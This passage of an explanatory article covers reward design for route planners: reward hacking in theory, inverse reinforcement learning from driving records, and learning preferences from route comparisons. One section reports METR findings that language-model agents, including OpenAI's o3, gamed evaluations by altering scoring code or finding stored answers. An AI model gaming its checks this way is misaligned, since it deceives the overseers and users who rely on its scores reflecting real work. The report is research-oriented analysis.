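where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves one return and worsens the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one of the rewards is allowed.

Suppose the true weight is *a* = 3 and the written weight is *a* = 15, with *b* = 0.5. On the first trip, both rewards rank the main road first, the coast road second and the motorway third, so they are unhackable for those three routes. The coast road's return is −45 under both rewards. If the agent instead chooses at random, taking the motorway one day in five and the main road otherwise, its average return is −43.2 under the true reward, which is better than the coast road, and −57.6 under the written reward, which is worse. Including this policy makes the rewards hackable, even though taking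 the main road every day is still the best policy under both.

Hackable pairs of rewards are typical. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each road, and a randomising agent can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the map permits by adjusting its probabilities. If two such sums both vary across policies but rank them differently, some small shift raises one and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. Such a shift exists even among policies very close to the best, so excluding bad policies does not prevent hacking.

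A planner that chooses from a short list of routes is better off, because for any finite list of policies that don't all use the roads identically, there is an unhackable reward that differs from the true one but still ranks some policies above others. For instance, lowering *a* from 3 to 2.5 makes the coast road and the motorway tie at −45, but the main road stays first and no preference is reversed.

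Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show how much a designer can leave out of a reward. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, omissions are safe if together they matter no more than the least important thing included. Travel rewards rarely meet this condition, because they include differences of a single minute and most omitted features are worth more than that.

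The definition is arguably too strict, as the paper concedes. It counts reversals between policies that no agent would learn, and a hackable reward may never cause harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead compares the agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true one under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the written reward gives the agent a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition.

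This definition of hacking fits the second trip well if the driver normally pays the toll, because the agent with *a* = 15 leaves her 42 minutes worse off than before. But if she has always had an "avoid tolls" switch on, the agent takes her usual free road, so no hacking has occurred by this definition, even though the toll road would have saved her 42 minutes.

### Right for one driver, wrong for thousands

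A reward can also match each driver's wishes perfectly and still produce a bad result when many drivers follow it. Suppose a main road always takes 15 minutes, and a residential street takes 8 minutes when empty plus a minute for every 50 cars on it. Every driver wants only to arrive quickly, so the right reward for each is −1 per minute.

The first driver to use the street saves seven minutes. Others follow until 350 cars are on it and it takes 15 minutes, the same as the main road, so nobody gains by switching. If only 175 cars used it, each would take 11.5 minutes, and together the drivers would save more than 600 minutes.

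*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains this kind of result as an externality, a harm to people who had no say in the decision. With 350 cars on the street, one more adds just over a second to each of the other trips, or seven minutes in total, and the added driver's reward includes none of that delay. Charging each driver for the delay would hold the number of cars at 175, but it would still not account for the effect on people who live on the street.

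The evidence that navigation apps fill side streets with traffic is weak for such a common complaint. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) states that apps send long-distance traffic through residential areas, sometimes for a negligible saving, and that the effects include noise, pollution, danger near schools and blocked access to hospitals. It cites a 2017 newspaper report for this and has no measurements of its own.

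*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. The share of drivers who followed the advice rose from zero to 100 per cent, while the rest took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations. When every driver followed the advice in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent in Rome, depending on the service.

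The crowding was on main roads. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on motorways and major roads rose from about 18 to 36 per cent. In Rome, where the advice added traffic to roads that were already busy, several services raised total emissions by as much as 9 per cent once enough people used them. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption, so following the same advice is not always harmful. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel showed much the same pattern.

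These results don't rule out the side-street problem. Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes based on typical traffic to exclude the effects of accidents and roadworks, but an app is probably most likely to send drivers through a residential street during a sudden jam. They also cite earlier studies that found traffic moving from highways to local streets.

A service could spread drivers over several routes, but some would get a slower route than their neighbours and might ignore it. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that current services optimise each request separately, because they can't make drivers comply.

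### Would testing catch it?

A reasonable objection is that designers test their software, and that a route planner's mistakes are easy to notice. A driver sent an hour out of her way to save $6 will probably complain. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

The objection is mostly right about a wrong weight, if the designer chooses the test trips well. A single trip on which a $6 toll saves 36 minutes is enough to tell *a* = 3 from *a* = 15. On a known map, the designer can easily find such a trip by sorting possible trips by minutes saved per dollar and showing the driver a few from across the range. A random sample of short city trips could miss the error.

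Testing helps less when the reward omits a feature. If the reward ignores bends and the designer measures success by that reward, a route full of bends passes. To catch this, someone has to ride in the car, or at least look at the route with a passenger in mind. Designers usually developed driving rewards by trial and error, yet some of those rewards still scored a crash above staying parked, which shows how much testing can miss.

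Because behaviour can change suddenly, testing an agent may not show how it will behave once it becomes more capable. A designer who had tested only the small networks in the merging experiment would have seen cars merge properly. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, without the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detector for each task scored between 71 and 89 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, so a designer would not know in advance which one to trust.

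A small trial can be misleading about collective effects. In the Italian simulations, low adoption slightly increased the variety of roads in use, and in heavy traffic it reduced emissions. Variety began to fall only once somewhere between a quarter and a half of drivers followed the advice, so a city that ran a pilot with one driver in ten would have seen only benefits.

### Language models that exploit their scorers

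Since 2025, evaluators have reported many cases of language-model agents getting high scores by exploiting the scoring system. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests AI models, describes agents that altered the scoring code or found the stored answers instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of software tasks and in every run of one research task. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI's safety documentation for the model also acknowledges cheating, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). These agents resemble the car on the scenic loop because they collect a high score without doing what the designer wanted. But a planner with *a* = 15 has no information about the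 driver's real wishes and no way to change the formula. When o3 was asked ten times about one of its plans, it answered each time that the plan went against the user's intention. METR also notes that the models receive no reward for their scores in its tests, so they probably learned to cheat in training.

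## Can the reward be learned from the routes people drive?

A driver who could never put a number on *a* or *b* still chooses roads, and each choice is evidence about both. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from such choices a reward function that would explain them. Abbeel and Ng presented it as a remedy when they wrote that they could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* traces the idea back to Rudolf Kálmán, who proposed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control.

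### What one trip reveals

Suppose an observer sees the driver take the main road on the first trip. If the driver chose the best road by her own weights, the main road's return of −42 is at least as high as the motorway's −30 − 6*a*, so *a* is at least 2. It is also at least as high as the coast road's −55 + 20*b*, so *b* is at most 0.65. Both conditions hold for *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, but they also hold for *a* = 500 and *b* = −4, which would describe a driver who strongly dislikes both tolls and the sea.

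Other trips narrow the range. If she pays $6 to save an hour, *a* is at most 10, and if she refuses to pay $6 to save 18 minutes, *a* is at least 3. The useful trips are those where the toll is close to the most she would pay for the time saved. A thousand more commutes on the main road, with the same three roads to choose from, would not narrow the range further.

Some of the ambiguity would remain with any number of trips. Doubling every weight changes no choice, so the running example fixes the weight of a minute at one. Without that convention, a reward of zero for everything would fit every driver's choices, since all routes would be equally good.

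Real drivers also make inconsistent choices. Suppose a driver pays $6 to save 18 minutes on Tuesday, which requires *a* to be at most 3, but refuses to pay $6 to save 24 minutes on Thursday, which requires *a* to be at least 4. No value of *a* fits both choices, so a method that assumes perfect choices cannot find one.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by matching averages. Returns are weighted sums, so an agent whose trips average the same minutes, tolls and scenic kilometres as the driver's earns the same average return, whatever her weights are. But different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. If a second free road also takes 42 minutes, the agent can divide the main-road trips between the two in any proportion.

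### The maximum-entropy model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the mixture that matches the driver's averages and otherwise shows as little preference as possible. In the example, that mixture splits the trips evenly between the two equal roads. Formally, it is the matching mixture with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

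The derivation is short if travel times never vary. (The version here simplifies one by Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.) Write *P*(*r*) for the probability of route *r*, *f*(*r*) for its list of features, and *F* for the driver's average features. The task is to maximise −Σ *P*(*r*) log *P*(*r*), subject to the averages matching and the probabilities adding up to one. Each condition gets a multiplier, θ for the features and μ for the total:

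−Σ *P*(*r*) log *P*(*r*) + θ · (Σ *P*(*r*) *f*(*r*) − *F*) + μ × (Σ *P*(*r*) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each *P*(*r*) is zero, so −log *P*(*r*) − 1 + θ · *f*(*r*) + μ = 0. Rearranging gives

*P*(*r*) = e^(θ · *f*(*r*)) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^(θ · *f*) over all the routes. But θ · *f*(*r*) is a weighted sum of features, which is to say a return. The multipliers are the reward weights, and a route's probability grows with the exponential of its return.

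To find the weights, a program maximises the log-probability of the routes the driver took. For an average trip this is θ · *F* − log *Z*. The derivative of log *Z* is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

*F* − Σ *P*(*r*) *f*(*r*)

or observed features minus expected features. The program nudges the weights in this direction and repeats until the two agree.

For example, the driver might take the main road on seven of ten trips, the coast road on two and the motorway on one, averaging $0.60 in tolls and 4 scenic kilometres per trip. If the program starts from *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, and each five minutes of return counts as one unit in the exponent, the model predicts the main road for 54 per cent of trips, the coast road for 30 per cent and the motorway for 16 per cent. The predicted averages are $0.98 in tolls and 5.9 scenic kilometres per trip. Both are higher than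 the driver's actual averages, so the program raises *a* and lowers *b* until they settle at *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.34.

The five-minute unit was an assumption about how erratic she is. If the unit is ten minutes instead, the same ten trips give *a* = 5.2 and *b* = 0.02. The first fit describes a fairly consistent driver who likes the coast, and the second describes an erratic one who barely notices it. Under the first fit she should pay a $6 toll to save 25 minutes, but under the second she should refuse. The method gives unique route probabilities, but it gives unique weights only if the trips vary enough, although Snoswell and colleagues write that it leads to a unique set of weights. One trip with three roads isn't enough to determine three numbers.

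### Taxis in Pittsburgh

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked junction by junction. A backward pass starts at the destination and calculates a total for every junction. For each road out of a junction, it multiplies the exponential of the road's reward by the total at the road's far end, then adds up the results. A road's share of its junction's total is the probability that a driver there takes it. A forward pass then sends one unit of traffic from the start, splits it at each junction according to these probabilities, and records how much uses each road, which gives the expected features.

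They tried the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, recorded around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments. They discarded about 30 per cent of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The 22 features covered road type, speed, lanes and turns, but not tolls or scenery.

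Given a start and a destination, the model's most likely route covered at least 90 per cent of the taxi's actual route on 53.0 per cent of the test trips. A model that chose the fastest route reached that level on 43.1 per cent of trips. An older method, which looks for weights that make the observed route score higher than every alternative by a margin, reached it on 46.6 per cent.

A third competing model did nearly as well, at just over 50 per cent, but it has a defect. It assigns probabilities one junction at a time, by comparing the best route available after each turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same town and two of them share their first stretch. The model treats the first junction as a choice between two equal options, so it gives the separate route half the trips and the other two a quarter each. These proportions can change on the return trip, whereas the maximum-entropy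 model gives each route a third in both directions.

This even-handedness also distorts predictions when routes overlap. If the map contains two versions of the coast road that differ by one short street, the model counts them as separate routes. In the example above, the coast's share then rises from 30 to 46 per cent, although the driver has gained no real choice. Transport researchers have developed many corrections for overlapping routes, according to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022).

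### 110 million trips in Google Maps

The 2023 Google Maps study applied the same family of methods to a road network with 200 million states. It used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for testing, all from one two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

They compared the learned reward with two simpler ones. One was predicted travel time alone, and the other added penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

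| Exact matches, per cent | Travel time | With hand penalties | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 38.9 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| Cars, nine test cities | 40.3 | 42.7 | 50.3 |
| Two-wheelers, nine test cities | 45.1 | 44.8 | 55.6 |

The paper reports these results as relative improvements of 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers (mopeds and scooters) over the hand-set penalties. For cars the rise is about seven percentage points, and the learned reward still missed about half the routes. The measure is strict, because a route of a hundred segments counts as a miss if one turn is different. The predicted and actual car routes shared 72 per cent of their segments, compared with 69 per cent with the penalties. No planner could reach 100 per cent if two drivers take different roads from the same street to the same shop.

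For two-wheelers, the hand-set penalties slightly reduced the number of exact matches but raised the overlap a little. The engineers' intuitions about bad roads may have suited cars better than two-wheelers.

The researchers' new algorithm models a driver's choices in detail only for a set number of steps ahead, called the planning horizon. From each point on the driver's actual route, it assigns probabilities to many possible routes up to the horizon, in proportion to the exponential of their reward, as in the maximum-entropy model. Beyond the horizon, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route, which a standard search finds quickly. An infinite horizon gives the maximum-entropy model, a horizon of one step gives the junction-by-junction model, and a horizon of zero gives the margin method. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy.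 The researchers suggest that people may also weigh nearby options in detail and approximate the rest, but this is a guess based on a small difference in accuracy. The algorithm beat the next-best learning method by only 0.2 percentage points on each type of vehicle. The researchers call this significant, but they accept p-values up to 0.122, and the usual limit is 0.05.

They also kept the reward of every road at or below zero, so the agent can't gain reward by driving in circles. The maximum-entropy model also needs the exponentials of all the routes' rewards to have a finite sum. Suppose every junction offers two ways to keep driving without arriving, each with a scaled reward of −0.5. Each extra step doubles the number of routes and multiplies the exponential of each by 0.61, so each step adds 1.21 times as much to the sum as the step before, and the sum is infinite. At −1 the factor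 is 0.74 and the sum is finite. The researchers prove a general version of this condition, and they saw training become unstable as rewards approached zero. A finite horizon, which limits the number of steps in a route, removes the problem.

### A gate in Nottingham

In the nine cities, just over half of the improvement over the hand penalties came from a part of the reward that has little to do with preferences as a driver would describe them. Besides the ordinary features, the largest model had a separate adjustable number for every road segment, 360 million in all, with a penalty that kept most of them near zero. A neural network using only the features matched 46.3 per cent of car routes in those cities, and adding the individual numbers raised this to 50.3 per cent.

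One of those numbers is for a road in Nottingham. The map marked the road as private property because it has a gate, so the planner gave it a large penalty and sent people on a long, narrow detour. But the gate is never closed, and drivers drove through it. The model learned what the paper calls a "large positive reward" for the segment, which corrected the error. The paper does not explain how this fits with rewards that can't exceed zero. Presumably the correction cancels the penalty without taking the total above zero.

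In Spokane, the same mechanism gave a large negative reward to a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable. In Syracuse, it allowed routes through another gated road. That road is occasionally closed, so the correction will sometimes be wrong.

For someone who wants a good route, it hardly matters whether a number reflects a view or a badly labelled gate. A popular coast road could receive a correction without anyone having measured its scenery, which partly avoids the measurement problem. But the number applies only to that road. It can't be transferred to a coast road that few people have driven, or converted into a value of *b*. The road properties listed in the paper include distance, surface, speed limit and road type, but not tolls or scenery, so the study doesn't estimate *a* either.

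The researchers trained separate models for different regions of the world and tested each model on the other regions. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. Some of the fall could equally come from differences in the roads or in how well the map describes them. The Nottingham case shows that the models learn both local preferences and these differences in the roads or the map.

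### Sundays, Mondays and delivery rounds

Even within a region, one set of weights may have to cover very different trips. Suppose a driver wants the coast road on Sunday and the motorway on Monday, and her records contain equal numbers of each. A model with no information about the day can fit these records with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.95, which puts the coast road and the motorway at −36 and the main road at −42. The weights fit her records very well, but the model can't tell which of the two tied roads she wants on a given day.

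In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues already let taxi drivers' preferences depend on context. Zhao and Liang do this with a neural network whose inputs are the road, the turn and circumstances that can include the destination, the purpose of the trip, the time of day and the weather. This avoids setting a separate weight for every combination of circumstances. Including the destination lets the reward for a road change with it, in case drivers become choosier as they get closer.

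Zhao and Liang report better predictions on Shanghai taxi records than standard choice models gave, including for destinations that were not in the training data. But a model can learn the effect of a circumstance only if the data includes that circumstance or something correlated with it, as Sundays are with leisure.

Another approach does without *a* and *b* and rewards a route for resembling past ones. Pan and colleagues (the team that studied past routes, not the one behind the merging cars) tested this in 2025 on delivery rounds with 20 customers. Their reward is

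reward = −(1 − β) × distance − β × (links missing from past routes)

where a link is a direct drive from one stop to the next. Their program generates pairs of routes and learns to favour the one with the higher reward. On average, 12.5 per cent of the links in its routes differed from the past ones. A well-known program that minimises distance had 28.6 per cent, and two earlier methods for learning drivers' habits had 36.9 and 55.3. On rounds it had not seen in training, the figure rose to 26.5 per cent, while the earlier methods were above 64.

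These differences are large, but the researchers generated the past routes themselves instead of recording them from drivers. They multiplied each distance by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, solved for a good route with the altered distances, and made 29 random variations of it. Real drivers' habits may be less regular. The best result also came with β = 1, where the reward ignores distance and is just the measure the researchers used to score the routes.

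Copying past routes also works badly when prices change. If the motorway toll falls from $6 to $2, a driver with *a* = 3 should switch to the motorway, because its return rises to −36. A program that has learned her weights can calculate this, but one that rewards resemblance to her past routes will keep choosing the main road until her history includes enough motorway trips.

### Roads the driver never considered

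All these methods assume that drivers have rejected the roads they don't take. If the driver has never heard of the coast road, her choice of the main road is no evidence about *b*, so the upper limit of 0.65 no longer holds. If she knows the road but thinks it takes 70 minutes, her choice shows only that *b* is at most 1.4. Zhao and Liang cite studies showing that people often take routes far from the shortest path. Those people may care about things other than distance, or they may not know the shortest path.

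Random mistakes do less damage than mistakes the driver makes every time, because the exponential model allows for random ones. If she overestimates the coast road's travel time on every trip, more data will only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong value of *b*.

It is sensible to learn from taxi drivers because they know the roads. The routes in Google's study, however, come from trips in active navigation mode, so each driver was receiving directions at the time. Suppose 60 drivers in 100 follow a suggestion to take the main road without thinking, and the other 40 split evenly between the main road and the coast. The records would then show 80 on the main road and 20 on the coast. With five minutes to the unit, a program would infer *b* = 0.30, although the even split among the drivers who chose for themselves implies 0.65. A planner using 0.30 would keep suggesting the main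 road, and drivers who followed the suggestion would add to the apparent evidence that people like it.

It is hard to tell how many drivers were following Google's directions. The planner with hand-set penalties matched only 43 per cent of Google's car trips, so not all drivers were following its routes. But it used travel times from past traffic, and live directions may have differed from its routes for that reason alone. The researchers accept that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what people want.

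Cleaning the data introduces another bias, which could be serious for scenic preferences. Ziebart's team removed trips that were too circular, and Google's researchers later removed trips that contained loops. Loops often come from GPS errors or drivers looking for parking, but filtering them out could also remove scenic drives, such as a Sunday trip out along the coast and back.

### Preference or mistake?

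Suppose a driver refuses a $1 toll that would save her an hour. She may object to toll roads so strongly that *a* is above 60, or *a* may be 3 and she turned on "avoid tolls" years ago and forgot. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a good planner would keep her off the toll road only in the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is completely general. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Without some assumption about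 the planner, an agent that acts on its inferred reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that very bad explanations are among the simplest. For the driver on the main road, three of these are:

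- She wants nothing, and takes the main road automatically.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only desire is to do exactly what she does at each junction.
- She is perfectly irrational, and always does what she least wants.

A short program can build any of these from a full description of her behaviour. The true explanation can also be reversed by negating her reward, so that she loves tolls and delay, and replacing her planner with one that minimises the return. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

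The true explanation is probably longer than the three bad ones, since it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, which they support by pointing to the variety of human biases and disagreement over what counts as rational. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* says more simply that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

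Critics of the conjecture argue that the bad explanations start from a description of the behaviour, and that the shortest way to describe human behaviour may be to describe what people want and how they go wrong. A search through ever longer programs would then find the true explanation first. This is a fair point, though neither side has a proof, and it doesn't address the reversed explanation. The critics reply that anyone can reverse a theory twice in physics too, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless there. But two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for a physicist. A route planner uses the inferred reward and discards the account of the driver's mistakes, so the two explanations would send her down different roads.

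In practice, designers get round the argument by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The two point out that people must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. The maximum-entropy model assumes that drivers are more likely to take better routes, which rules out the reversed driver. Google's researchers began training from travel time plus the hand-set penalties, which built in the assumption that people want to arrive soon. Few travellers would object to either assumption. Neither helps with the forgotten switch, however, because that driver's mistake is consistent and looks sensible.

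A driver's mistake can even help the designer learn the reward, if the designer knows what the mistake is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever it wants, while an optimistic one risks the hole to reach the larger reward. Only the optimist's path reveals which reward is larger. Similarly, suppose the coast road and the motorway both flood so often that every careful driver takes the main road. An observer learns nothing about preferences for tolls or views from the careful drivers, but can learn something from one who always expects the roads to stay dry.

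### Driving and being driven

A program could infer a driver's preferences correctly and still give her a ride she doesn't want, if she wants something different as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. They studied driving style, such as the distance to the car in front, rather than choice of route. Each student first drove a test track. In a later session, the students rode in simulated automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They weren't told that one of the styles was their own.

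Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and on average they preferred more defensive driving. They mostly thought they preferred their own style. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46 and 67 per cent had failed to identify their own. The preferred style correlated strongly with the style they took for their own (0.86), which correlated only weakly with how they had driven (0.40).

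This evidence is limited, because the study had only 15 young participants and used a simulator that doesn't move. The statistical test also counted each student's choices on different tasks as separate data points, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The gap between actual and preferred style varied with the task and was significant on only two of the four. Still, Basu and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven.

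Something similar could apply to routes, although the study did not test it. A passenger can read or look out of the window, so suppose a minute of riding bothers the driver only 60 per cent as much as a minute of driving, while tolls and views matter as much as before. Measured in minutes of riding, *a* rises from 3 to 5 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.83. The coast road's return is then about −38, against −42 for the main road. She would therefore want an automated car to take the coast road, but none of the trips she drove herself would have shown this preference.

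## Can people supply the reward by comparing routes or describing what they want?

A driver's past trips show only which roads she chose among those she knew, when she was the one driving. A designer can ask her what she would pay on an unfamiliar road, or how she would like an automated car to drive her. She might answer by picking the better of two routes or by describing what she wants in a sentence. Either is much easier for her than writing down *a* and *b*, but a program then has to turn her answer into those numbers.

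### What one comparison reveals

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is again the Bradley–Terry model, written here with the two routes' returns, *G*₁ and *G*₂, and the driver's sensitivity to the difference between them, *k*:

*P*(route 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × (*G*₁ − *G*₂)))

She is equally likely to pick either route when *k* = 0, and she almost always picks the one with the higher return when *k* is very high.

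Suppose she doesn't care about scenery, so *b* = 0, and the program starts with equal odds on only two toll weights, *a* = 1 and *a* = 3. Her sensitivity is 0.2 per minute. On the first trip, the main road's return is −42, while the motorway's is −36 if *a* = 1 and −48 if *a* = 3. The main road is six minutes worse if *a* = 1 and six minutes better if *a* = 3, so the formula gives her a 23 per cent chance of choosing the main road with the first weight and a 77 per cent chance with the second.

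She chooses the main road. Using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the starting probability of each weight by the probability of her answer under that weight. It then rescales the results, 0.5 × 0.23 and 0.5 × 0.77, so that they add up to one. The probability of *a* = 3 rises from 50 to 77 per cent. A second, independent answer of the same kind raises it to 92 per cent, because each answer multiplies the odds of *a* = 3 by about 3.3.

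The calculation assumes that her answers are independent. If she sees the same screen twice in a minute and repeats herself, the second answer adds almost no information, but the program will still report 92 per cent.

### Choosing the question

Some questions aren't worth asking her. On the second trip, where $6 saves an hour, the toll road is ahead by 54 minutes if *a* = 1 and by 42 minutes if *a* = 3. She will almost certainly pay the toll in both cases, so her answer won't help determine which weight is right.

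In active preference learning, the program chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and two equally likely weights have an entropy of one bit. For each possible question, it calculates the entropy that would remain after each answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts that average from the current entropy.

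| Question | If *a* = 1 | If *a* = 3 | Expected gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 to save 12 minutes | Toll road ahead by 6 | Free road ahead by 6 | 0.22 |
| $6 to save 60 minutes | Toll road ahead by 54 | Toll road ahead by 42 | Under 0.001 |
| $30 to save 60 minutes | Toll road ahead by 30 | Free road ahead by 30 | 0.98 |

The first and third questions have the same tie point, two minutes per dollar, but the third has higher stakes, so the model expects a much clearer answer. (Whether any answer is worth an interruption is a separate matter, since a planner has no need to ask when every plausible weight leads to the same route.)

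### Questions about roads that do not exist

No road in the running example charges $30, but a program can ask about one anyway. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *CRED*, built a method that invents road conditions in order to ask more telling questions. Like the running example, it assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features. It keeps a large sample of weight lists that fit the answers so far, and prepares each question in three steps:

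1. It draws weight lists from the sample and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another.
2. For each list, it trains an agent as if those weights were the true ones and records the agent's route.
3. It calculates the expected gain for every pair of routes and keeps the best pair.

On the first trip, *a* = 1 produces the motorway and *a* = 3 the main road, so the program would ask the user to compare those two. On the second trip, both weights produce the toll road, so there is nothing to compare. An outer loop deals with this by trying new road conditions. It runs the three steps on each set of conditions and uses the gains found so far to choose which to try next. The user then sees the most informative pair from all the conditions tried.

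Tung and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of different terrains and on a delivery task with real streets. The delivery task used distance, travel time, and climbs and descents as features, but not tolls or scenery. The program generated its questions using an artificial network of nine junctions and twelve roads, where it could change all three features of every road. The researchers then tested the learned weights on OpenStreetMap streets within 500 metres of a central point.

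CRED was compared with two existing methods. One picks the best question from a set of random drives. The other trains an agent on the average of the current weight lists and has it make a random move a quarter of the time. The comparison also included two partial versions of CRED, each using only one of its two ideas. The table shows the average percentage by which each method's return fell short of what the user's true weights would have achieved.

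| Method | Terrain grid | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random drives | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Average weights | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Average weights, invented conditions | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| Varied weights, fixed conditions | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| CRED | 0.70 | 0.01 |

CRED also needed fewer questions, about 15 compared with about 25 for random drives. On the street map, the paper describes its advantage as a 97 per cent reduction in the shortfall, but the shortfall was only a third of one per cent to begin with, and the paper marks the differences as statistically significant only for the grid. Each of CRED's two ideas did worse alone on the map than random drives did, so the map results support using the ideas together but not separately.

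The more serious limitation is that all ten users were simulated. Each was a list of weights, chosen to differ from the others, for the same features the program used. A simulated user trades these features against each other at exact rates, whether the road is invented or real. A person might agree to an imaginary $30 toll more readily than to a real one, or might object to the price without considering the hour saved. Economists face the same difficulty when they ask people to choose between hypothetical trips.

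### When people do not choose as the model assumes

The 92 per cent figure assumes a sensitivity of 0.2. If the driver is more erratic, with a sensitivity of 0.05, the same two answers justify only 65 per cent, so the program is overconfident even though its arithmetic is correct.

Accidental answers can distort the estimate more. Suppose her true weight is *a* = 1 and, when asked whether to pay $6 to save an hour, she taps the free road by accident. The model allows for errors but treats large ones as extremely rare, so the probability of this answer is about one in 49,000 if *a* = 1 and one in 4,400 if *a* = 3. Because the answer is eleven times as likely if *a* = 3, the probability of *a* = 3 jumps from 50 to 92 per cent. One accidental tap on an easy question counts as much as two considered answers on the first trip. If the designer assumes that, say, 5 per cent of all answers are random,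 the slip barely moves the estimate.

A consistent error is harder to fix. Take a driver with *a* = 1 who also dislikes stopping at booths, enough to drive ten extra minutes to avoid one. For her the motorway is worth −46 on the first trip, so she picks the main road about 69 per cent of the time. In ten such questions, she might choose the main road seven times. A program with no term for booths would then assign a 99 per cent probability to *a* = 3, and more questions of the same kind would raise that probability. On a road where $20 saves 40 minutes, the program would count the toll as 60 minutes and avoid the road, although to her the toll and the booth together are only as bad as 30 minutes of driving. Questions with different tolls would expose the problem, but only if someone checked whether any single value of *a* fitted all the answers.

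Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry assumption can be limiting and also use an alternative that assumes answers contain no errors. Each answer then permanently rules out part of the range, so choosing the main road on the first trip eliminates *a* = 1. This method learns quickly when the answers are perfectly consistent, but inconsistent answers from a driver can leave no weight that fits them all.

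### Turning a request into weights

A traveler can mention tolls, scenery, a deadline and a carsick passenger in one sentence, while learning about all four from route comparisons would take many comparisons. Several recent systems use a language model to read the request and an ordinary search algorithm to plan the route.

A practical reason to have a language model only interpret the request is that it can be worse than a search algorithm at planning the route. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAP*, tested both arrangements on errands such as visiting a bank and a supermarket on the way from an airport to a university. When the language model Gemma 2 9B planned the route itself, it completed 53 per cent of the errands and its routes averaged 54 kilometres. When it only interpreted the request, the search algorithm completed 94 per cent with routes of about 30 kilometres.

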